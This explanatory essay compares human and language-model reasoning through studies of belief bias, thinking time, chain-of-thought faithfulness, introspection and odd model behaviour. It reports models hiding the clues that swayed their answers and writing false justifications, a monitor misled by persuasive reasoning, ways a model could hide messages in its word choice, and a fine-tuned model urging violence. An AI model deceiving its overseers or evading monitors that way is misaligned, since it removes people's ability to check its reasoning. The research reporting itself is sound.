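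A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means that it determines every verdict. For direct answers, the two differences were about 36 and 6 percentage points, giving a score of 0.213. With a chain of thought, the score fell to 0.014.

The two differences also show that this model's bias was not quite the same as people's. The model mainly erred by rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions, whereas people mainly err by accepting invalid arguments with plausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test people on the same arguments, so the human results in this comparison come from older experiments.

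They also looked for the cause of the bias inside the models. They took the average activations for arguments that a model labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64 in their two main models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the plausibility direction could change whether a model labeled an argument valid, so the overlap can cause the bias. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in a brain.

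A chain of thought doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote steps that looked logical but still ended in the plausible answer. The models had at most 512 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, far fewer than reasoning models often use.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. This bias was below 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, but 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 47 for Llama 3.2 3B.

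The large belief-bias figures are unreliable, because the measure counts nonsense conclusions about "blargs" and "zimons" as unbelievable. Given the mix of arguments in the test, a model that answered "invalid" every time would be right on 78% of the cases where logic and belief agree and 26% of those where they conflict. It would score a belief bias of 52 points even though its answers didn't depend on the conclusions. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so much of its apparent bias may come from a tendency to answer "invalid". This problem doesn't affect the four best models, which were right at least 97% of the time in both groups.

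The best models' answers therefore now largely follow valid logic, at least for short syllogisms, so "inferential" is a better description of them. These models also no longer show belief bias, the mistake most people make of letting a conclusion's believability affect their judgment of whether it follows. That removes one reason to think that their procedure resembles ours. Poddar and colleagues conclude that these models behave more like formal logic engines than like human reasoners. But people trained in logic can also learn to ignore believability, so a lack of belief bias is not alien in itself.

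### Thinking time

In the preprint *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of reasoning models' chains of thought with the time people took on the same problems, across four areas of reasoning. Within a task, people took longer on the problems for which a model wrote more. The types of problem that took people longest also needed the longest chains of thought.

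Question length could explain the match between people's response times and models' token counts, because people need more time to read long questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined this for problems that ask for the most likely explanation. Question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After the researchers removed its influence from both the times and the token counts, a clear relationship between the two remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

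Many reasoning models also have a setting for how much effort they use. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing this setting did not change how well a model's effort matched people's. The match therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular token budget. The paper warns that token count is a coarse measure of computation.

Another follow-up, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), separates noticing that a problem is difficult from deciding how long to work on it. People and models can both notice the difficulty and still take very different amounts of time, because a person who gives up on a puzzle answers quickly, while a model may continue for thousands of tokens.

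Critics have asked whether the written steps measure the effort of thinking at all or are only "performative scaffolding". De Varda has replied that the length of the steps can predict how long people think even if the steps are not faithful. That is right about prediction, but the result is limited evidence about procedure, because some problems are harder for almost any method. A person and a simple search program would both take longer on a larger maze, although they might explore it differently. Stronger evidence would come from problems that are hard for one plausible method and easy for another.

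### Thinking aloud

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared more than 170,000 chains of thought, the steps models write out when solving a problem, with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards and checking one's own progress.

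The people used more abstraction and thought more about the concepts involved, while the models more often listed surface details. On loosely defined problems, the models tended to work in sequence, although more varied approaches were associated with success. Prompting with a better structure improved some models' results, so the models were sometimes capable of an approach they did not use by default.

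This is more direct evidence about procedure than response times are, and it points to a difference. But 54 recordings are a small sample, people don't put every step into words, and a model's chain of thought may leave out what determined its answer.

### A model fitted to human choices

If a language model learns to make the same choices as people, that might suggest it works as they do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a model can match people's choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, which they wrote out as text. The data contained over 10 million choices from more than 60,000 participants. They called the resulting model Centaur.

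In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did. It did well even when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. It predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did, which suggests that ordinary training on text had not produced all of this human-like behaviour.

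Critics doubt that Centaur explains how people think. Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested it outside the conditions it was fitted to and found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits in a memory test where most people can repeat about seven. Liu and Ding (2025) replaced a task's instructions with an order to choose a certain option every time. Centaur often kept making the choices people had made under the original instructions, so it seems to have relied on patterns in the data rather than on understanding the task.

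Both objections concern procedure, so they don't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate. Centaur may still be useful for planning experiments or finding patterns existing theories miss. But it learned from the same kind of behaviour it has to predict, so its success is weak evidence that people and language models reason in the same way.

### The same answer by different routes

A person and a program can make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose a person is told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists. She imagines a few of each, sees no artist among the chemists, and concludes that no artists are chemists. A program could reach the same conclusion by copying "no" from the first premise and joining the two words that appear only once. Given time to imagine another case, the person might correct her answer, but the program would not. To tell the two methods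 apart, researchers have to find problems or conditions in which the methods give different results.

In one of the circuit studies, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium often completed a syllogism correctly by suppressing the repeated term, a procedure no one could have learned about from its answers alone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that human-like performance does not establish a human-like mind.

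Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the steps it has written and revises them is reasoning, even if it reasons differently from people. They would ask whether the reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like". This is a sensible way to judge what a system can do, but it leaves open whether the procedure is alien. They also expect such reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and direct experience of the world.

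### Altered problems

A model can do well on a familiar test because it has seen similar questions. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore altered a type of analogy problem that earlier work had used to compare GPT-3 with people. In the usual version, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the same change should turn "i j k l" into "i j k m". In the altered version, the prompt supplies a shuffled alphabet. If that alphabet begins "h q d m t r" and "h q d m" becomes "h q d t", then "q d m t" should become "q d m r".

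People remained accurate on the altered problems, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. This suggests that the models had relied on the familiar alphabet more than people had. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), who had run the earlier comparison, replied that the altered problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which is a separate difficulty for language models. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems about as well as people.

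Their reply shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule if it had help applying it. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The result also predates reasoning models, which can write out the alphabet and count through it.

Irrelevant details can cause similar errors. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a study by Apple researchers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He still has 190 kiwis. All the models did substantially worse on problems with such additions. The essay calls these failures unhumanlike, but establishing that would require knowing how people do on the same altered problems. Schoolchildren can also be misled by a number that seems to be there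 for a reason.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, found that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, failed completely once puzzles became large enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the failure.

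The study's design makes these results hard to interpret. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that a full list of moves could exceed the model's output limit. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could solve the 15-disc version. He also pointed out that the study had counted models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

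Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, the models handled versions with over 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages, so part of the original finding holds. That finding is weak evidence about whether models differ from people, because the Apple study had no human participants and few people could write out the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs without a mistake.

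### Pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted a task that psychologists use to study how people picture machines. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to work out a pulley system's mechanical advantage, which is how many times it multiplies the force on the rope. With a mechanical advantage of 4, someone can lift a weight using a force equal to a quarter of its weight. The models were given the code for drawing each of 810 diagrams, not the pictures.

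The models gave the exact answer 23 to 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, and irrelevant features such as the thickness of the rope had little effect. The researchers infer that the models used the shortcut of counting pulleys. This often gives a rough answer, but some pulleys only change the rope's direction and add no force.

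In two further tests, the models had to choose which of two systems had the greater advantage. In the first, one system worked and the other was a random jumble of the same parts. The models usually chose correctly, scoring 0.8 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1. In the second, the parts of the other system were connected but transferred no force to the weight, and the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. The models could apparently represent roughly where the parts were, but not how force would pass through them.

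In earlier research, people seemed to imagine the parts of a pulley system moving one after another. The models' results don't fit that pattern, although the comparison is indirect. People in that research looked at diagrams, and most would find it much harder to imagine a pulley system from drawing code. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

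### Language: similar scores, different patterns

The clearest sign that models and people use different procedures may be a small pattern within results that otherwise match. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a study by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Their ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4o when the sentences appeared alone.

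Context affected people's and models' ratings differently. When people read some other text first, they rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower, so their ratings move towards the middle. A picture has almost no such effect on people, but the models' ratings moved towards the middle after a picture too. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can ignore an image while judging a sentence, whereas a model processes it as part of the context. The overall correlation alone would not have shown this difference.

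Language models that receive a few examples can match or beat people at verb agreement in nested clauses. A difference in memory may partly explain this. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen, who argue that models have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, while people's memory is limited.

Other gaps remained in models from 2024 and 2025. Ilinykh and colleagues had people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, write stories about the same sequences of film images. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. A longer prompt narrowed the gap, with people at 0.48 and the best model at 0.46. The human stories were also much less predictable. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 14 when calculated with Qwen3-VL, compared with between 3 and 4 for the other models' stories.

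Lappin suggests that this may support the intuition that human stories are more original and reflect deeper understanding. The coherence scores are better evidence of a difference in quality than the perplexity scores. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign a high probability, and other models with similar training will probably assign those tokens a high probability too. A different sampling rule could make their stories less predictable without making them more human.

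## What models say about their own reasoning

People often judge a model's reasoning by what the model writes about it, but such an account can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by carrying a 1, although its circuit had estimated the total and looked up the last digit. Haiku wrote this description after it had answered, so the description did not affect the answer. A chain of thought could affect the answer, because the model writes it first and later forward passes take it as input. It often reads as an orderly argument, but researchers have to test whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

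### Planting a clue

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask it again with a clue that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the clue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the clue in its chain of thought.

Some answers change merely because of sampling, so a careful test has to allow for this. Suppose each question has four options. With the clue, 20% of answers move to the hinted option and 4% move to the other two new options. Each of those two attracted about 2%, so chance probably accounts for 2 of the 20 points as well, and the clue for the remaining 90% of the switches. If the model mentions the clue in 22.5% of all the switches, and only where it had an effect, the corrected rate is

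$$\frac{22.5\%}{0.9}=25\%$$

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested two early chat models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version of the prompt, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in another, the user suggested an answer. Such changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks.

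One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that Rooney plays soccer and that the eighteen-yard box is part of soccer. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf, and answered "implausible". The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

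Those models lacked the reinforcement learning that teaches newer ones to reason at length. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two models that had it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a clue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the clues pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the clues.

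These rates cover only cases in which a planted clue changed the answer. Most questions contain no such clue, so the rates don't show that most chains of thought are false. Leaving out a clue is also different from inventing a reason. Suppose a clue points to answer C, so the model examines C more closely, finds a good argument for it and writes that argument down. The argument may have led to the answer even though the model never mentioned the clue.

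Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a clue can influence the written steps in this way. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the clue test passed other measures of faithfulness. These explanations are still incomplete because they omit a factor that mattered, but the clue test alone can't show whether an explanation is incomplete or invented.

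### When a model has to write its reasoning down

If a prompt mentions a professor's opinion, a model can pick the suggested option in one forward pass, without writing anything about the remark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Its researchers gave models clues that took several steps to decode. When a model couldn't decode a clue without writing out the steps, its chain of thought almost always showed that it had used the clue. A second model reading the chain of thought could usually detect that a clue had influenced the answer, even when the first model didn't acknowledge it.

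The limited number of steps in a forward pass helps explain this result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) adds that models have trouble suppressing information in their chains of thought even when told to.

Many researchers want to use the chain of thought to supervise models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that this method will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

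METR's finding is good evidence that chains of thought on hard tasks contain steps the model actually uses, but weaker evidence that they contain its reasons for choosing one approach over another. For example, a model might compare two suppliers after reading that the manager prefers one of them. It may have to write out the costs to add them up correctly, but it can give more weight to the preferred supplier's strengths without writing down why.

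Bau told Persuasion that developers train models not to produce offensive or biased text, and that models then tend to avoid it in their chains of thought too. If so, a chain of thought without biased remarks is poor evidence that bias had no effect on the answer.

A persuasive chain of thought can make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the records that contained violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which could make one too likely to accept another's justification. In other published tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch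 problems they had missed, so the effect depends on the monitor and the task.

### Do the steps mean what they appear to mean?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects to treating these texts as thoughts. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that models write in the style of someone thinking because they learned from text in that style. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't necessarily make the steps valid or meaningful.

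An experiment by his group supports part of this argument. The researchers trained small transformers to solve mazes, using examples that each contained a record of every step a search program had taken, followed by the correct path. The program follows fixed rules, so the researchers could check automatically whether the steps a network wrote were valid. The trained networks often found the right path after writing invalid steps. A network trained on mazes paired with the records of *different* mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

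A network trained on mismatched records can't have learned to use them to search the maze it was given. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate text can accompany good answers without describing how a network found them. But these networks had never learned a human language. A large model has already learned in pretraining how words such as "carry the 1" are used, and METR's models wrote down intermediate results that they needed.

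Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning for a particular task by changing that reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model answer. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, the model isn't relying on their apparent meaning. Kambhampati is right that an orderly written argument isn't enough to show that a model is inferential, because the answer might not depend on the argument.

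### Odd words and mixed languages

Some chains of thought don't read as orderly arguments. One from OpenAI's reasoning models contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions" and then repeats several of them more than ten times. The model o3 referred to "watchers", apparently people who might look at its work. Other chains of thought switch between languages, as Bau described.

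In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn lists six possible causes of the strange language in models' chains of thought, more than one of which could apply. The first is that the model is developing a more efficient language. A word such as "watchers" takes on a slightly special sense, then more words do, until people can no longer follow the text. If so, removing the odd words should make the model's answers much worse, because the model uses them in its reasoning. 1a3orn also expects the frequencies of these words to follow the same statistical law as those of words in human languages.

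Another possibility is that the words are spandrels, or by-products with no function. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more probable. If a model happens to write a good step, repeat a word and then reach the right answer, training reinforces the repetition as well as the step. If the repetition has no function, removing it should do little or no harm.

The odd words might also help a model move on from a failed idea. When a model keeps writing variations of the same idea, they fill its context, and a few hundred irrelevant tokens could weaken their influence. After one burst of repeated words, a model wrote that it was going insane and should step back, and then returned to the task. 1a3orn also suggests that the odd words could come from deliberate obfuscation, natural drift in the language, or conflict between tendencies that the model learned in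 training.

The evidence so far best fits the view that the odd words are by-products, though not conclusively. A commenter cites a report by the AI company Meta, in which gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning but sometimes increased later, when successful attempts happened to contain it. Another commenter, who was writing a paper on the subject, thinks that removing the odd words would make answers slightly worse. He points out that this is hard to test because removing them also makes the text unlike what the model normally writes, which could itself lower accuracy.

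Chains of thought that mix languages present a similar problem. DeepSeek discouraged mixing in R1 by rewarding the model for the share of words in the target language. If the target was English, a 200-word chain of thought with 30 Chinese words would score 170/200, or 0.85. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, perhaps because switching languages had helped it reason. But any extra demand in training might have had the same effect.

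Some people worry that ordinary-looking words could carry a hidden message. A commenter notes that a model could write "firm plan", "robust plan" or any of six other versions with nearly the same meaning. Choosing among eight options conveys three bits of information:

$$\log_2 8 = 3$$

Forty such choices would convey 120 bits, enough for about 15 characters of plain text. 1a3orn replies that "robust" and "reasonable" already differ in meaning, so a model would gain little by adding a second code to their ordinary meanings. Reinforcement learning also seems mostly to strengthen a model's existing habits, and researchers have found it difficult to teach models to reason in hidden codes. These are good reasons not to assume that a code exists, but they don't rule one out.

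Commenters reported strange text from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and, to a lesser extent, QwQ. They considered Anthropic's models an exception and suspected that the company trained for readability or edited what it showed. If so, a more readable chain of thought isn't necessarily more faithful to the model's reasoning.

None of these examples shows that models have alien concepts. "Watchers" is an unusual word for something people understand, and a by-product expresses no concept. One commenter repeats "math math math" in her head to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics. A private language would contain alien concepts only if some of its words stood for distinctions that people couldn't learn to make.

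### Asking a model about its own activations

A chain of thought is usually about the problem, not the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can also report on its own activations. Because models are trained on many descriptions of thinking and could produce a convincing report from those alone, Lindsey changed the activations himself so that he would know what a correct report would contain.

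He first found a direction for a concept by subtracting baseline activations, such as the average for other words, from those for the concept. He then added this direction to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

$$h' = h + s\,(h_{\text{concept}}-h_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *h′* for the changed ones and *s* for the strength of the change. He told the model that researchers might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. After he added a direction for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

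In the successful cases, the model reported that something was unusual before it had named the concept, so the information had to come from its activations. If it had written about shouting first and then said that it noticed the concept, it could have inferred this from its own words.

Opus 4.1 was among the best models in the test, and it succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey inserted nothing, the model almost never claimed to notice anything. A report was therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose he inserts a concept in 100 of 200 conversations, and the model correctly reports 20 of them with no false alarms. A report then raises the probability that he inserted something from 50% to 100%, while a denial lowers it only to 44%, because 80 of the 180 denials are wrong.

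Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, it more often said it had meant to write "bread" and gave a reason. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

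The ability is real but narrow and unreliable. Models usually missed weak insertions and produced confused text when an insertion was too strong. Researchers can confirm that a model named the right concept, but not the details it added about what noticing the concept was like. The experiment also differs from ordinary use, in which developers don't insert concepts into models. Lindsey doesn't claim that the results show human-like self-awareness. Later work on the J-space may explain part of the ability, since it identified activations that a model can put into words.

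### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists planted clues for people long before anyone did so for language models. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Yet 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all denied it.

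This resembles the test by Turpin and colleagues in which option A was always right. In both cases, position affected the choice, and the explanation left it out. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their choices from common ideas about what makes someone choose a product, such as its quality, rather than observing those causes. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 may have a similar source, since the model had learned from many explanations of how people add.

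People also explain choices they never made, much as the model did when it defended the word "bread". In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Some gave reasons that applied only to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

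Unfaithful reports alone therefore don't make a process alien, since people give them too. But shared mistakes don't show that people and models explain themselves in the same way. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. A person who writes out her working is a closer comparison, but the classic experiments didn't test that.

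Models can misreport their own reasoning, so how humanlike or strange a chain of thought seems isn't enough to show whether the model's procedure is humanlike or alien.

### Why chains of thought are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI has tried to keep chains of thought informative by not grading them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the results of reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. He now says that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, for three reasons:

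- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning process and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning.

The last reason weakens METR's reply over time. METR found that models reveal their working when they can't do a task without it, but they need it for fewer tasks as they improve. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which GPT-6 Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks, odds of 1 to 4, Astra would solve about 68%.

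OpenAI's view of the second reason changed within a year. In March 2026 it measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their chains of thought. Larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and additional post-training. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which Understanding AI quotes, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The decline seems to have continued, since thezvi quotes a similar finding about the next version in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

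In November 2026, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI examined the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predicted text better after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase models' ability to control their chain of thought. This differs from the March finding that control fell with more post-training, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

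### What is known about Astra's design

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra repeats part of its internal computation before it writes a token. This technique is called "recurrent depth" or "looped transformer". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block. A 100-layer network that runs a block of 40 layers twice passes each token through 140 layers without needing additional weights.

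The intermediate results in such a loop never appear as text. Some researchers call them "neuralese", although the vectors that ordinary transformers pass between layers can't be read directly either. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the method until a model could do all of its reasoning without text.

The reported loop is plausible, but OpenAI's public statements don't confirm it. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That is close to a confirmation, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. In the statements that news reports quote directly, Pachocki doesn't describe a loop, and he promised to give more details of the architecture later. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred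 to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Understanding AI later described the loop as fact but didn't cite any description of it by OpenAI.

Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, a loop could not replace a long chain of thought. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through up to 100,000 layers in sequence. Doubling the depth would allow the same number in 500 tokens, but a single forward pass would still have only 200 layers.

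It is less clear how much a loop would affect monitoring. Pachocki said in September that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The November study, which he helped to supervise, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Both statements can be true because better pretraining also improves this kind of reasoning. OpenAI has not said how much pretraining and architectural changes each contributed to Astra's results.

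## Odd behaviour found in trained and released models

Arguments that language models are alien often rest on cases in which a model did something nobody expected. How strongly such a case supports the argument depends on whether a person could do the same and whether anyone could have foreseen the behaviour from the model's training. An explanation found afterwards doesn't show that the behaviour was predictable, because people can usually think of a cause for a failure they have already seen. An explanation is much more convincing if it can also be used to predict where the next failure will occur.

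### Tokens that derail a model

In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some strings made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave strangely. When they asked a model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it produced "distribute". The string was the username of a frequent poster on Reddit.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces these "glitch tokens" to a mismatch between the tokenizer and the model. Developers build the tokenizer first, and a username that is common in the text they build it from can get its own token. If they then leave most of that text out of the model's training data, the token rarely appears in training. Its vector stays close to its random starting values, so the later layers receive input they were never trained to process.

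This explanation also helps predict which tokens will cause trouble. Land and Bartolo searched the weights of many models for tokens that looked untrained, then prompted the models to confirm that these tokens caused trouble. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) looks for such tokens without access to the weights, by checking where a model has low confidence in its next token.

People have no close equivalent of this failure, because a reader who has never seen a username can still copy its letters. The model receives a single unfamiliar token instead of those letters. As with the letters in "strawberry", the difference comes from the model's input rather than its reasoning.

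### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In 2024 several chat models ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. That October the research organisation Transluce examined a similar error in Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.8. The active neurons included some associated with the attacks of 11 September and others associated with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible neurons, the model gave the right answer.

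That intervention is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the error in one small model. It doesn't show that larger models went wrong for the same reason. Dates, section numbers and software versions also put 9.11 after 9.9, so a model has many chances to learn the wrong order.

The explanation came after the error, but it could be tested on new cases. Few chapters of the Bible have as many as 73 verses, so if the verse neurons cause the error, the model should make fewer mistakes when it compares 9.73 with 9.8.

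Schoolchildren make the same mistake when they read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number and decide that .11 is more than .9. The answer is therefore not alien to human reasoning, although a child is unlikely to reach it by association with Bible verses.

### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT would insist that a seahorse emoji existed, produce a different emoji, correct itself and try again. There has never been a seahorse emoji. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, published by heise online, describes a long, confused reply containing various emoji but no seahorse.

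Theia Vogel, who investigated the behaviour, points out that many people share the models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists (quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, 2025). Models may have learned it from people, or both may have made the same reasonable guess, since so many other sea animals have an emoji. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

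*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a separate explanation, by Brian Huang, for the string of wrong emoji. To write an emoji, a model has to build a vector close to the one for that emoji's output token. For a seahorse, it combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but no token matches the result. The model can choose only among existing tokens, so it probably writes a different emoji. It then receives that emoji as input and writes a correction.

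Huang's account fits what researchers know about the forward pass. If it is right, other emoji that people wrongly remember should cause similar trouble, which can be tested. A person with the same false belief would look through the emoji on her phone and fail to find a seahorse before she sent anything, whereas the model can take account of its choice only after writing it.

According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon. They may therefore have answered correctly only because they had access to text about the failure. For the same reason, a correct answer from a newer model is weak evidence that developers have fixed the underlying weakness.

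### Broad misconduct after narrow training

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that additional training on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, changed how GPT-4o responded to questions about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

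Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither dataset had the same effect. Since the educational version also contained insecure code, the flaws alone can't explain the change, and what they imply about the writer's intentions seems to matter.

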